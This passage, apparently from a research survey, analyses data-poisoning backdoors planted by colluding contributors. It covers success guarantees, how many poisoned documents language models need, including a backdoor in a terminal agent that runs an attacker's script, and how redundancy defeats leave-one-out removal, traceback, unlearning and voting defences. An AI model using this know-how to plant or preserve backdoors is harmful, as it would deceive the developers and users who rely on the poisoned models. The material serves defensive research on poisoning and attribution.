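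When members changed both text and label, the group reliably controlled the model with fewer than 125 résumés, well under 0.5% of the dataset. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés in the target class, or 1%, 2% and 5% of the dataset for the three classes tested. Even then, the model included the target among its predicted skills but did not consistently rank it first. Randomising some of the training labels made the text-only group much more successful, as the theory predicts, because carelessly labelled data contradict the group less. Longer training also helped the group, but the spacing of the character hardly mattered.

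The theory does not explain the threshold. If a trigger never occurs in ordinary data, ξ is zero and the formula guarantees that a group of any size, even one person, succeeds completely, because it assumes that the platform knows the exact distribution of the data. A real network needs a certain amount of evidence, and the formula does not specify whether that amount is a share of the data or a fixed number of examples. This question matters especially for large language models.

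A platform's size also affects how well a group can plan. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025) point out in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* that a group with more members can estimate the platform's data more accurately and so choose a better strategy. A group made up of one per cent of users has 10,000 members on a platform with a million users, but only 100 on a platform with 10,000. Large platforms may therefore be more vulnerable than small ones to groups with the same percentage share.

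### Groups that steer the parameters

Hardt and colleagues also consider a group that wants the platform to end up with particular model parameters. Let G₀ be the size of the average gradient of the loss on ordinary data at those parameters, which measures how hard ordinary data push training away from them. Let G₁ be the size of the opposite push that the group's examples can produce. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), the group can succeed by supplying a share G₀/(G₀ + G₁) of the data, which is 1% when its push is 99 times as strong. G₀ is small for parameters that fit ordinary data well, as a backdoored model's do, since the model behaves normally without the trigger.

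For neural networks, whose losses are not convex, the group needs to see the current model and adjust its data at every training step, as clients in federated learning often can. The group can then bring the model to its target if the gradients on ordinary data stay small enough along the straight line from the starting parameters to the target. The résumé experiments don't test this result.

### Who has a reason to join

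A group also has to recruit its members. In a simple model by Hardt and colleagues, each member receives a benefit equal to the group's success rate, S(α), and loses c by taking part, while outsiders receive a fraction γ of the benefit. A self-interested person would join only if S(α) > c/(1 − γ). If c is 0.3 and outsiders receive half the benefit, the group must already succeed more than 60% of the time.

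For a backdoor, γ could be close to 1, because anybody who learns the trigger can use it without having poisoned any data. Separate colluders, unlike one person with several Sybil identities, would then have little reason to do their share of the poisoning.

### Several groups with different plans

Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, extend the guarantee to any number of groups. For an optimal classifier, group c has

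S_c ≥ 1 − ξ_cΔ_c(1 − ᾱ)/α_c − ω(ᾱ − α_c − β_c)/α_c.

Here ᾱ is the combined share of all the groups, α_c is the group's own share, and β_c is the share of other groups with the same target label. The overlap ω (the paper writes ξ without a subscript) is the largest share of any other group's altered data that carries this group's trigger. The second subtraction is a penalty for competition, and it disappears if the triggers never coincide or if all the groups have the same target label.

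Suppose three groups each have 1% of the data, with ξ_c = 0.1% and Δ_c = 1.

| The three groups' plans | Guarantee for each group |
|---|---|
| Same label | 90.3% |
| Different labels, no overlap between triggers | 90.3% |
| Different labels, 10% overlap | 70.3% |
| Different labels, identical triggers | No guarantee |

The guarantee in the first row is too low for groups that also share a trigger. Together they plant the same data as a single group of 3%, whose guarantee is 96.8%. The proof counts only a group's own examples in its favour, so allies can remove the competition penalty but can't otherwise raise the guarantee.

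Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, repair this by giving each other group a positive or negative conflict score. At a particular triggered example, the score is negative if the other group's data support the target label, zero if they do not bear on it, and positive if they support a rival label. The group prevails there when its own support is larger than the sum of

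- the other groups' conflict scores, each multiplied by that group's share,
- the opposition from ordinary data, and
- an allowance for classifier error and sampling error.

For M groups of equal size and total size ᾱ, this gives three cases. Groups with the same trigger and label act as one group of size ᾱ. Groups whose triggers do not coincide each act alone with size ᾱ/M, so three groups that split 3% equally each have the strength of 1%. Groups that put different labels on the same trigger have no guarantee as long as ordinary data do not favour their labels. This last result is somewhat pessimistic, because the calculation adds up all of a group's rivals even when those rivals contradict one another, as they do when three colluders use three different labels.

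A group that wants to compute its guarantee can use its members' original examples to estimate what ordinary data looks like, but it also needs the combined conflict from the other groups. The platform or a trusted intermediary might publish that total. Otherwise, the group can assume that the others resemble groups it knows about, or that every other group opposes it. The last assumption is safe but leaves out any benefit from allies. Colluders who agreed on a trigger and label beforehand already know most of what they need.

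The 2026 guarantee also accounts for chance in finite samples. At 95% confidence, one of its deductions is 14.8 percentage points for a group with 100 members in the training data and 1.5 points for a group with 10,000. This deduction depends on the number of members, not their share.

Battiloro and colleagues computed these guarantees for simulated neighbourhood records, which a city uses to choose one of four measures against heat and flooding. In one simulation, four groups together held 40% of 500,000 records and planted the same pattern. When the groups were similar in size, their average guarantee was 0.97 if they chose the same label and close to zero if they chose different ones. When they shared a label but one group was much larger than the others, the average was 0.25, because the three small groups had too few members for a useful guarantee. The small groups' attacks could still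 succeed, because all four groups were training the model to follow the same rule, and the small ones would benefit from it even if they could not prove so in advance.

A second simulation had 2 million records and two groups with different labels. One group set 17 of the 18 features to chosen values and the other set 13, which left the first group some uncontested examples. The first group needed 31,000 to 36,000 records for a guarantee of 10%, almost regardless of the two groups' combined size.

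The researchers also checked the guarantees against classifiers trained on altered data. They used 30 configurations each of synthetic records and US census data. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did at least as well as the guarantee in all 60 cases. Logistic regression fell short in two synthetic cases, where a linear model could not represent the data well. The guarantee was informative in only 43 of the 60 configurations, and the check did not include neural networks.

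### Two groups in one language model

A neural network can treat two triggers as the same even when the people who designed them consider them different. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (Karan, Karahalios and colleagues, 2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. Each group inserted its own character every 20 words and changed its members' labels.

The researchers used two pairs of characters as triggers. The characters in the first pair occurred fewer than 30 times in the 25,000 training résumés, and those in the second pair never occurred. When the groups used the first pair with different target labels, they did not harm each other, and at low participation each did slightly better than it would have alone. With the second pair, success fell from nearly 100% for a group acting alone to about 25% in the worst case. The researchers traced the difference to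 DistilBERT's tokenizer, which converts text into the units the model processes. The tokenizer gave both characters in the second pair the same representation, so the groups had unknowingly put conflicting labels on one trigger.

Two groups that deliberately used the same character for different labels also had lower success rates, while groups with different characters and the same label lost almost nothing. A larger group could partly overcome this conflict. In one conflicting pair, a group needed about twice as many members as its rival to succeed. A tokenizer that merges two characters could help colluders, because they could plant what is effectively one trigger using text that a filter would treat as different.

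The same researchers tested a film recommender with groups of 10, 20 and 50 users who gave chosen films the highest or lowest rating. This attack has no trigger, but the number of participants again mattered more than how similar their tastes were. Two groups helped each other when both promoted films or both demoted them. A promoting group and a demoting group hindered each other, even though they came from very different clusters of users.

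### When members make mistakes

All of these groups follow instructions perfectly. *Sync or Sink* covers groups in which some members do not. Let α₁ be the share of the population that follows the plan, α₂ the share that tries but gets it wrong, and α their sum. For an optimal classifier,

S ≥ 1 − (α₂/α₁) × ω × Δ₂ − ((1 − α)/α₁) × ξ × Δ.

Here ω is the share of the mistaken members' data that still carries the correct trigger, and Δ₂ is how strongly those data favour some other label over the target.

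With ξ = 0.1% and Δ = 1, a group of 1% has a guarantee of 90.1%. If one member in five mistakenly uses an unrelated trigger, the guarantee falls to 87.6%, because the mistake only makes the group smaller. If those members instead use the correct trigger but all attach the same wrong label, the guarantee falls to 62.6%.

The experiments again used DistilBERT and the résumé data, this time with 20,000 training résumés and 15 runs for each condition. Group members were supposed to insert a curly bracket every 20 words and change the label to the target. The researchers had up to half of the members insert a different character or put the bracket in random places, and in some runs these members also used random labels. Misplaced brackets reduced the attack's success less than wrong characters did. Wrong characters reduced it more when they were drawn from the model's whole vocabulary than from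 a set of four. When members made mistakes only in the text, groups of 0.5% or more remained fairly successful. When the same members also used random labels, the success of a 0.5% group fell from nearly 100% to below 60%.

Networks generalise between similar triggers, so a résumé with an exclamation mark instead of a bracket can still help the group if it has the group's target label, but works against it if the label is different.

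One comparison suggests that mislabelled examples weaken a group's attack. A group that supplied 0.25% of the training set with a 10% error rate did better than one that supplied 0.5% with a 40% error rate. In a training set of 20,000, the smaller group had about 45 correct résumés and 5 faulty ones. The larger had about 60 correct and 40 faulty, so it did worse despite planting more correct examples.

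The formula predicts this damage poorly. If wrong labels are spread evenly, no rival label has an advantage over the target, and Δ₂ is close to zero. The formula then assigns no greater penalty to members who chose wrong labels than to those who chose the right one. Simple instructions about labels would help human colluders avoid such mistakes. An attacker who generates every contribution with one program can avoid them altogether.

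### What the guarantees leave out

The formulas give lower bounds, and actual success may be much higher. When a fifth of the group attaches the wrong label, the guaranteed success rate is 62.6%, but correct examples outnumber wrong ones four to one, so an optimal classifier would usually give the target label. A low or missing guarantee is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe.

A high guarantee applies only if the classifier is close to optimal for the data it receives, including the rare triggered examples. A network may not meet this condition if its training stops early or it cannot represent the trigger. The theory also assumes that the group's members are a random sample of the population before they alter their data. The road-sign colluders, who poison only stop signs, break that assumption. The 2026 framework allows some departure from it but gives a weaker guarantee, and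 it still requires groups with no members in common and a finite set of possible inputs.

None of these models includes a defender who removes members. The second group in *Sync or Sink* could represent infiltrators, who add contradictory data but don't remove anyone. One can still recalculate the simple guarantee after a removal. If the platform discards one road-sign colluder's photographs, the poison rate drops to 2.2%. With ξ = 0.1% and Δ = 1, the guarantee for the remaining two colluders then falls only from 96.8% to 95.6%. With a more common sticker (ξ = 1%), it falls from 67.7% to 56%.

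## Why removing one contributor may leave the backdoor in place

Whether the 200 stickered photographs left after one road-sign colluder's removal still produce a backdoor depends on how many the model needs. Suppose contributor i supplies m_i poisoned examples, all with the same trigger and target label, and the model learns the backdoor whenever it trains on at least T of them in total. If M is the sum of all the m_i, the backdoor survives the removal of contributor j when

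M − m_j ≥ T.

For several removals, subtract all the removed contributors' examples from M.

Suppose the backdoor needs at least T = 250 poisoned examples to work, and ten colluders supply 50 each, for a total of 500. Removing one colluder leaves 450 examples. Removing five leaves 250, which is still enough, so in this model catching half the group does not weaken the attack. Removing six leaves 200, and the backdoor fails.

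A large group needs few extra examples to keep the backdoor working after one member is removed. If the backdoor needs T poisoned examples and k colluders contribute equally, each must supply T/(k − r) for it to survive r removals. With T = 250, ten colluders preparing for one removal need 28 examples each, or 280 in total, which is 12% more than the minimum. Two colluders would each need to supply all 250, or 500 in total.

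If a group supplied barely enough examples, removing one contributor can defeat the attack. For example, if five colluders supply 50 examples each, they have exactly the 250 needed, and removing any one of them defeats the attack. When the shares are unequal, the result depends on who is removed. If one colluder supplies 300 examples and four others supply 50 each, removing the large contributor leaves 200 and ends the backdoor, but removing all four small ones leaves 300, so the backdoor remains.

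### How many poisoned examples a language model needs

When the data pool grows tenfold, colluders must supply ten times as much poison if the backdoor needs a certain share of the data, but only the same amount as before if it needs a fixed number of examples.

The main evidence that a fixed number of poison samples is enough for language models comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half received about 20 training tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The rest, all with 600 million or 2 billion parameters, received half or twice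 as many tokens per parameter.

Each model's training data contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 tokens of gibberish. The attacker wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack.

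The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500, perplexity rose by more than 200 in models of every size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model, so the largest model learned the backdoor at a poison rate about 20 times lower.

Souly and colleagues assumed a single attacker, but their three document counts match three stages of the ten-colluder example: 500 documents with nobody removed, 250 with five colluders removed and 100 with eight removed. The attack worked with 500 and 250 documents but failed with 100. The threshold is therefore above 100 and no higher than 250, so the defender would have to remove between six and eight colluders. This inference assumes that the training program shuffles everyone's documents together and that the colluders' documents are as effective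 as a lone attacker's.

The same researchers found a similar pattern when they continued training Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion parameters, on text that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, across poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. The model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into the same batches (the groups of examples processed together in one training step). The researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on the poison. If so, colluders would not weaken the attack by scattering their examples through the data.

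They also fine-tuned finished models, which means training them further on a smaller dataset. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned the German backdoor with a success rate above 80% from 50 to 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number needed rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered a setting for the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model, from 16 to 1. When the learning rate fell steadily during the fine-tuning of another model, Llama 3.1 8B, poisoned examples placed at the end had little effect. A colluder whose examples arrive late in training may therefore add less than m_i suggests.

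The number can also be far higher than 250. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to plant a backdoor in an agent that types commands into a computer terminal. The trigger was meant to make the agent download and run the attacker's script. They poisoned only the pretraining data, the large body of text from which a model first learns language, and then trained the model on clean data to turn it into an agent. They counted an attack as successful on a prompt if the agent wrote the malicious command in at least one of 32 attempts.

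| Study and behaviour | Poisoned examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 100 | Failed |
| Souly and colleagues, gibberish | 250 | Worked at every model size |
| Souly and colleagues, German answers after fine-tuning | 50 to 90 | Above 80% success |
| Hu and colleagues, malicious command | 2,500 | Success on 1.4% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues, malicious command | About 500,000 | Success on 20.0% of prompts |

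The last two rows each come from a single training run of a model with 4 billion parameters. In an intermediate run with about 50,000 documents, the attack succeeded on only 0.8% of prompts. Hu and colleagues attribute the odd ordering to noise. These runs used a rare string of characters as the trigger. When the trigger was instead any file path containing the word "anthropic", the attack with the largest quantity of poison succeeded on 92.7% of prompts, averaged over three runs. The researchers did not try smaller quantities with that trigger.

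How the poison was written also mattered. The 92.7% success rate came from ordinary-looking documents that stated the rule as a fact. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour made up the same share of the training data but worked on only 3.2% of prompts. T therefore depends on the attack and the training process, and 250 is a reasonable value only for simple behaviours measured before further training. Colluders who want a difficult behaviour may need every example they contribute.

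### A gradual curve instead of a threshold

A real attack does not jump from 0% to 100% at one particular example. Souly and colleagues fitted equations to their results, and for Llama 3.1 8B the equation was

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β),

where n is the size of the fine-tuning dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The attack made the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. The table applies the equation to ten colluders who supply five poisoned examples each, with n held at 10,000.

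| Colluders removed | Poisoned examples left | Success rate from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 85.6% |
| 1 | 45 | 85.1% |
| 3 | 35 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 25 | 69.6% |
| 6 | 20 | 54.8% |
| 7 | 15 | 33.0% |
| 8 | 10 | 11.2% |
| 9 | 5 | 1.1% |

The first removal lowers the attack's success rate by half a percentage point, while the seventh and eighth lower it by about 22 points each. The redundancy argument still holds, but the backdoor no longer disappears at a definite point, so the defender has to decide what success rate is tolerable. It takes seven removals to get below 50% and nine to get below 5%. The choice is harder if the attacker can retry, because at a success rate of 11.2%, someone with ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 70% of the time.

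A group with little to spare is noticeably weaker after one removal, but its backdoor may still be usable. With five colluders contributing five examples each, removing one lowers the rate from 69.6% to 54.8%.

The shape of this curve is more reliable than its exact values. Souly and colleagues warn that many equations would fit their data and that small changes to the data could produce different ones. Their equation for GPT-3.5 Turbo reaches 80% at 32 to 37 poisoned examples, but their runs needed 50 to 90.

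### Why leave-one-out tests miss colluders

The obvious way to find a harmful contributor is to retrain the model without that contributor and see what changes. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, define the effect of removing a set S from the training data D as

I(S) = f(model trained on D without S) − f(model trained on D),

where f is whatever quantity the defender cares about. If S is a single example, this is a leave-one-out test, and if it is several, a leave-group-out test. For a backdoor, f could be the model's loss on a triggered input when the attacker's label counts as correct. Removing poison that matters then raises f.

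The same test can be applied to whole contributors, but colluders can defeat it. If ten colluders each supply 50 examples and the backdoor has a sharp threshold of 250, removing any one of them changes nothing. The test therefore gives each colluder a score of zero, the same as an honest contributor, although removing all ten would eliminate the backdoor. On the gradual curve, each colluder appears responsible for half a percentage point. The ten scores add up to about 5 points, while the whole group is responsible for nearly 86.

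Testing each contributor separately on top of clean data doesn't help either. One colluder's 50 examples are too few to create the backdoor, so nothing happens. A colluder escapes both tests whenever

m_j < T ≤ M − m_j,

which means that the contributor's own poison is insufficient and the others' poison is sufficient without it. If five colluders supply exactly 250 examples between them, the second condition fails and the leave-one-out test exposes all five.

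One remedy is the Shapley value, which averages a contributor's effect over every order in which the contributors could have joined. With a sharp threshold, it attributes a tenth of the backdoor to each of the ten equal colluders. Calculating it exactly requires training a model on every possible combination of contributors.

The defender could also use leave-group-out tests to look for a group whose removal makes a large difference. Ten contributors form 1,023 possible groups, which may be manageable for a small model. A hundred contributors form about 17 trillion groups of ten. Some defences avoid this search by training on overlapping sets of contributors chosen in advance.

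### Estimating the effect of a group

Influence functions estimate the effect of a removal without retraining. They first estimate how the model's parameters would shift if an example had slightly less weight, then how that shift would change f. The usual estimate for a group is the sum of the estimates for its members. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* that such estimates correlate well with the true effects of removing groups, even when the errors are large. They also showed that this correlation is not guaranteed. A defender could therefore use the estimates to choose which groups to test by retraining without them, but not to determine how much of a backdoor a removal would eliminate.

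Adding up individual effects ignores redundancy. Heo and colleagues correct for this with a second term:

I(S) ≈ (1/N) g·u_S + (1/2N²) u_S·H u_S.

N is the number of training examples, and u_S is the sum of the parameter shifts for the examples in S. The gradient g measures how f changes with the parameters, and H measures how g changes with them. If ten examples each produce the same shift, the first term is ten times its value for one example, and the second is a hundred times its value. When the second term is positive, the estimate for removing all ten together is larger than the sum of the ten separate estimates, as it should be for colluders.

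Heo and colleagues show that, in a simple two-class model, the interaction between two similar examples is positive if their labels agree and negative if they differ. Two stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" therefore count as redundant, while stickered signs with conflicting labels partly cancel each other out.

In comparisons with actual retraining on six combinations of dataset and model, including small neural networks, the corrected estimates ranked groups substantially better than the ordinary sum did. These experiments tested the removal of training data in general, not the detection of backdoors.

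Any such estimate is difficult for backdoors because removing the poison changes the model so much. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021) reports an average loss of 0.09 on triggered images in one attack, equivalent to a probability of about 91% for the attacker's label. After the poison was removed, the loss was 6.91, or a probability of 0.1%. In a simplified two-class calculation where the change in the model's output score is already known, the first-order estimate of the new loss would be about 0.9 and the second-order estimate about 4.3, so the second-order term recovers roughly half of the change that the first-order estimate misses.

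If the model had started out 99.9% confident, the second-order estimate would be only 0.1, because the loss is almost flat there. A group with plenty of spare poison makes this more likely, because it can train the model to be very confident. Shan and colleagues also tried ordinary influence functions on a simple backdoor in CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged images that were really poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned images that the method flagged) were both below 69%.

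### Tracing an attack back to its data

Shan and colleagues introduced poison traceback, a method for finding the training examples responsible for an attack that has already happened. The defender starts with a triggered input that the model misclassified. The researchers regard poisoning as a group effect, so their method judges groups of examples together.

The method first calculates how the model's final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from each training example. Examples that affect the model in similar ways produce similar changes, and the method uses these changes to split the data into two clusters. It then fine-tunes the model to forget one cluster while keeping the rest. If the loss on the attack input does not rise, that cluster is innocent and the method sets it aside. It repeats the process on the remaining data until it finds no more innocent data.

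In the CIFAR-10 attack, forgetting an innocent cluster lowered the loss from 0.09 to 0.02, because a larger share of the remaining data was poisoned. Forgetting a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91. The method identified the poisoned images with 99.5% precision and 98.9% recall.

Traceback is well suited to finding colluders' data because it ignores who supplied it, so all 300 stickered photographs should fall into the same cluster. The researchers did not divide the poison among contributors, but two of their tests resemble this case. In one, the attacker tried to split the poison into two clusters, and precision and recall stayed near 97% or higher against a face-recognition model. In the other, the attacker planted two triggers with the same target label and put both on the attack input, and precision and recall were still more than 98.4%. Traceback might therefore find the data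 of colluders with different triggers if the attack input carries all of those triggers. If it carries only one colluder's trigger, the method is designed to find only the data behind that attack.

The defender needs a reliable record of who supplied each image to trace flagged images to people. Even then, small errors can lead to false accusations. The CIFAR-10 attack poisoned 5,000 of 50,000 images, so at the reported precision the method would flag about 25 innocent ones. If each came from a different person, about 25 honest contributors would come under suspicion. The number of flagged images from each contributor is better evidence than a single match. Shan and colleagues also warn of false flags, in which an attacker designs a misclassification so that traceback leads to an innocent person. They recommend that a person confirm the result before any lasting action is taken.

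The method would also miss about 55 poisoned images. That might be enough to preserve a backdoor, since about 50 images per trigger were often enough in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*. Shan and colleagues studied the missed images in another attack, which used eyeglasses as the trigger. Removing them lowered the attack's success by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned images lowered it by 1.02%. The missed images were evidently weaker than most. But the rest of the poison was still in the dataset and could have kept the backdoor working, as in a leave-one-out test. Retraining with the missed images as the only poison would show whether they could sustain the backdoor.

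In federated learning, the server has no images to cluster. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, whose work appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, trace clients through their updates instead. During training, the server saves the model and the clients' updates from selected rounds. After an attack on input x with target label y, it gives client i the score

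s_i = −Σ α_t ∇ℓ(x, y; w_t) · g_t,i,

where the sum runs over the saved rounds in which the client took part. Here w_t is the model in round t, α_t is the learning rate, g_t,i is the client's update and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss. The score estimates how much the client's updates pushed the model towards the attacker's answer.

This scoring method can detect colluders that leave-one-out tests miss. Ten colluders who contributed equally to the backdoor receive equal positive scores, even if any nine of them would have been enough to create it. An honest client with many speed-limit photographs may also have a high score, so the server calculates a second score using a random input with the same label. Colluders tend to have a high first score and a low second one, while such honest clients have high scores on both. The server then groups clients with similar pairs of scores.

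The threat model allows for several malicious clients, which may be fake or real ones that the attacker has taken over. Jia and colleagues report that the method accurately traced malicious clients on five datasets, including under attacks designed to evade it. They also found that extending Shan's method to federated learning gave worse results.

Under this formula, a colluder who joins late would be hard to trace. Once the model confidently gives the attacker's answer, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, and so are the scores for later updates. The late colluder could then restore the backdoor after the server removed the others.

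### Removal before training, after training and from a finished model

If the defender removes a contributor before training, the model never sees that contributor's poison, and the condition M − m_j ≥ T applies directly. The defender usually has little evidence at this stage, because nobody has yet used the backdoor. (Outvoting a contributor's model is a different measure, because the data stay in the system.)

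Retraining after removal leads to the same result, apart from randomness in training, but requires another training run. Its advantage is that the defender may have a real attack to test against. If the attack still works after retraining without the suspect, either the suspect was innocent or other people supplied enough of the same poison, so this result alone is not enough to clear the suspect. In federated learning, blocking a client halfway through training stops its further updates but does not undo the effects of earlier ones. Starting again requires the remaining clients to repeat their work.

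Unlearning is an attempt to avoid retraining from scratch by changing the finished model to resemble one trained without the departing client. Researchers often test this with backdoors because the result is easy to measure. *Federated Unlearning* (2022) used groups of five and ten clients in which one client had put a trigger on 66% or 80% of its images. It compared the unlearned model with a retrained one and treated a lower backdoor success rate as better unlearning. *Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* (2025) also used one malicious client, which put a small white square on images of handwritten digits and labelled them "9".

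Forgetting a malicious client also removes the backdoor if that client acted alone. But if ten clients colluded, a model retrained without one of them still has the backdoor, so a perfect unlearning method would leave it in place too. A low attack success rate would then be a sign that the method had removed more than that client's contribution.

Some unlearning methods may accidentally weaken the backdoor that all the colluders share, because they make a model forget one client by training it to perform badly on that client's data. But if the other colluders then take part in further training to repair the model, they can teach it the backdoor again. A direct test would be to train a model with several colluders, remove them one at a time, and compare unlearning with full retraining after each removal.

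Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor regardless of who planted it. When Souly and colleagues trained poisoned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo on at least 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the success rate of the German backdoor fell below 30%. Similar training brought the rate close to zero in Pythia. These examples targeted the exact behaviour the attacker had planted, which a defender may not know. But the malicious-command backdoor with the file-path trigger survived clean training almost intact, succeeding on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage and 92.7% after the last.

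Removing a contributor can even activate a backdoor. *BadFU* (2025) describes an attack in which a malicious client behaves normally during federated training, then activates a backdoor by asking the server to forget some of the client's data. Colluders could divide this work, with one supplying stickered stop signs labelled "speed limit" and another supplying enough correctly labelled ones to keep the backdoor from working. If the defender granted a request to delete the second colluder's photographs, the backdoor would start to work. In the redundancy formula, that colluder has a negative m_j, so removing the photographs raises the total.

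## Voting among models trained on separate contributors

A defender who cannot tell which contributors are malicious can keep them all and try to outvote the bad ones. Dawson and colleagues attempt this with contributor-aware training, which trains one model per contributor and hides the other contributors' labels from that model. To classify a new photograph, the defender runs all the models and combines their answers into one.

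The training uses semi-supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled and unlabelled examples together. Each model still learns from the unlabelled photographs what road signs look like, so the collector doesn't have to throw any data away. The researchers suggest combining the models' answers by a simple majority vote or by a method designed for sources of unknown reliability, such as OpinionRank, which they used in their experiments.

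The tests of the defence used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, a set of German traffic sign images in 43 classes. Each dataset had five contributors, of whom one, two or three were adversaries. Each adversary supplied 10% of the whole training set, put a conspicuous trigger on all of its images and changed every label to its own target. The honest contributors supplied the rest in equal shares. The baseline was one network trained on the merged data.

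The table shows accuracy, so a low figure on triggered images means the attack worked. Where there were several adversaries, the range covers their different triggers.

| Dataset | Adversaries | Baseline, triggered images | Voting, triggered images | Voting, ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 9.8% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | 2 | 9.8% to 10.9% | 97.2% to 97.3% | 97.6% |
| MNIST | 3 | 9.8% to 10.2% | 93.9% to 95.7% | 95.1% |
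| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 12.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 8.5% to 12.1% | 93.4% to 93.5% | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 6.5% to 11.5% | 92.5% to 92.6% | 92.6% |
| GTSRB | 1 | 0.5% | 97.6% | 98.1% |
| GTSRB | 2 | 0.4% to 3.5% | 97.4% | 97.8% |
| GTSRB | 3 | 0.7% to 5.2% | 96.9% to 97.0% | 97.5% |

The baseline scores above zero mostly because some test images really belong to the target class. On MNIST with three adversaries, the results varied a good deal over the five runs, with a margin of error of 6.5 points for one trigger. With one adversary, voting also beat the baseline's 87.3% accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. However, the baseline used a different network and different training, so this doesn't show that separating contributors improves accuracy.

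The three adversaries had different triggers and different targets (classes 0, 7 and 4), so their wrong votes never added up. The experiment was also easier than it looks. Because each adversary relabelled all of its images, the labelled data for its model contained only one label, and such a model will probably give that label to every image, with or without a trigger. The five votes on almost any picture would then be 0, 7, 4 and two honest answers, and two matching answers beat three different ones. (The paper doesn't report the votes of individual models, so this is an inference from the design.)

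A model that labels every image "4" is also easy to discount, because it is usually wrong on ordinary images too. If an adversary poisoned only a tenth of its contribution, the resulting model would be harder to detect, because it would vote correctly on ordinary images, like an honest contributor's model, and wrongly only when the trigger appeared.

### Three colluders among five contributors

Dawson and colleagues did not test adversaries who share both a trigger and a target label. Under simple majority voting, the result can be found by counting votes. Suppose three of the five contributors each poison part of their data. Assume also that each colluder's model learns that colluder's backdoor, that no poison affects anyone else's model, and that every model is otherwise correct. The table shows the votes on an image with the first colluder's trigger, derived from these assumptions rather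 than measured.

| What the three colluders share | Votes for the first colluder's target | Votes for the correct label | Other votes | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4 | 0 | Correct label |
| Target label only | 1 | 4 | 0 | Correct label |
| Trigger only | 1 | 2 | 2, for different labels | Correct label |
| Trigger and target label | 3 | 2 | 0 | Target label |

With merged data, a shared target label was sometimes enough to make different triggers work. It isn't enough here, because each model has learned only one of the triggers. But the attacker can put all three triggers on the same image, which again produces three votes for the target.

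If the colluders share both a trigger and a target label, isolating one of them leaves a 2 to 2 tie, and the outcome depends on the tie-breaking rule. Isolating two restores the honest majority, 2 to 1. Colluders combine their poisoned examples when the data is merged. When each contributor's data trains a separate model, they combine votes instead, so each must supply enough poison to backdoor a whole model. Once a contribution is large enough to do that, its size no longer matters. The three adversaries in the experiments each contributed 10% of the data, so together they held 30% of the examples but 60% of the votes.

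If two honest models mistook the stickered sign for a speed-limit sign, the 7 to 3 majority against the three road-sign colluders would become a 5 to 5 tie.

OpinionRank might give a different result from a simple vote count. Weighting the models by their accuracy on ordinary images would not help much against colluders who poison only part of their data. A method that rewards agreement could favour the colluders, because their models all agree on triggered images.

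### Whether unlabelled poison is harmless

The count above assumes that one contributor's images cannot plant a backdoor in another contributor's model. Dawson and colleagues argue that a triggered image without its false label is just an image with some meaningless noise on it. But their CIFAR-10 and GTSRB models used FixMatch, a semi-supervised method that generates its own labels. FixMatch slightly alters an unlabelled image, for example by flipping it, and uses the current model to predict a label. If the model's confidence is high enough, FixMatch trains the model to predict the same label for a heavily altered copy. An attacker who can influence the predicted label therefore doesn't need to supply one.

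Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that an attacker can make a model misclassify a chosen image by adding images to its unlabelled training data. The attacker picks a correctly labelled image from the desired class and uploads a series of blends that lead gradually from it to the chosen image. The model labels the first blend correctly, then extends that label from each blend to the next until it reaches the chosen image. Poisoning 0.1% of the unlabelled data was often enough. The attack affects particular images, and Carlini did not study backdoors.

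Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, planted backdoors by covering images from the target class with a faint repeating grid and adding them to the unlabelled data. The model first assigns these images the correct target label based on the objects in them, then learns to rely on the grid because it is an easier clue. On CIFAR-10 with FixMatch, 100 such images, or 0.2% of the training data, gave an attack success rate of 88.1%.

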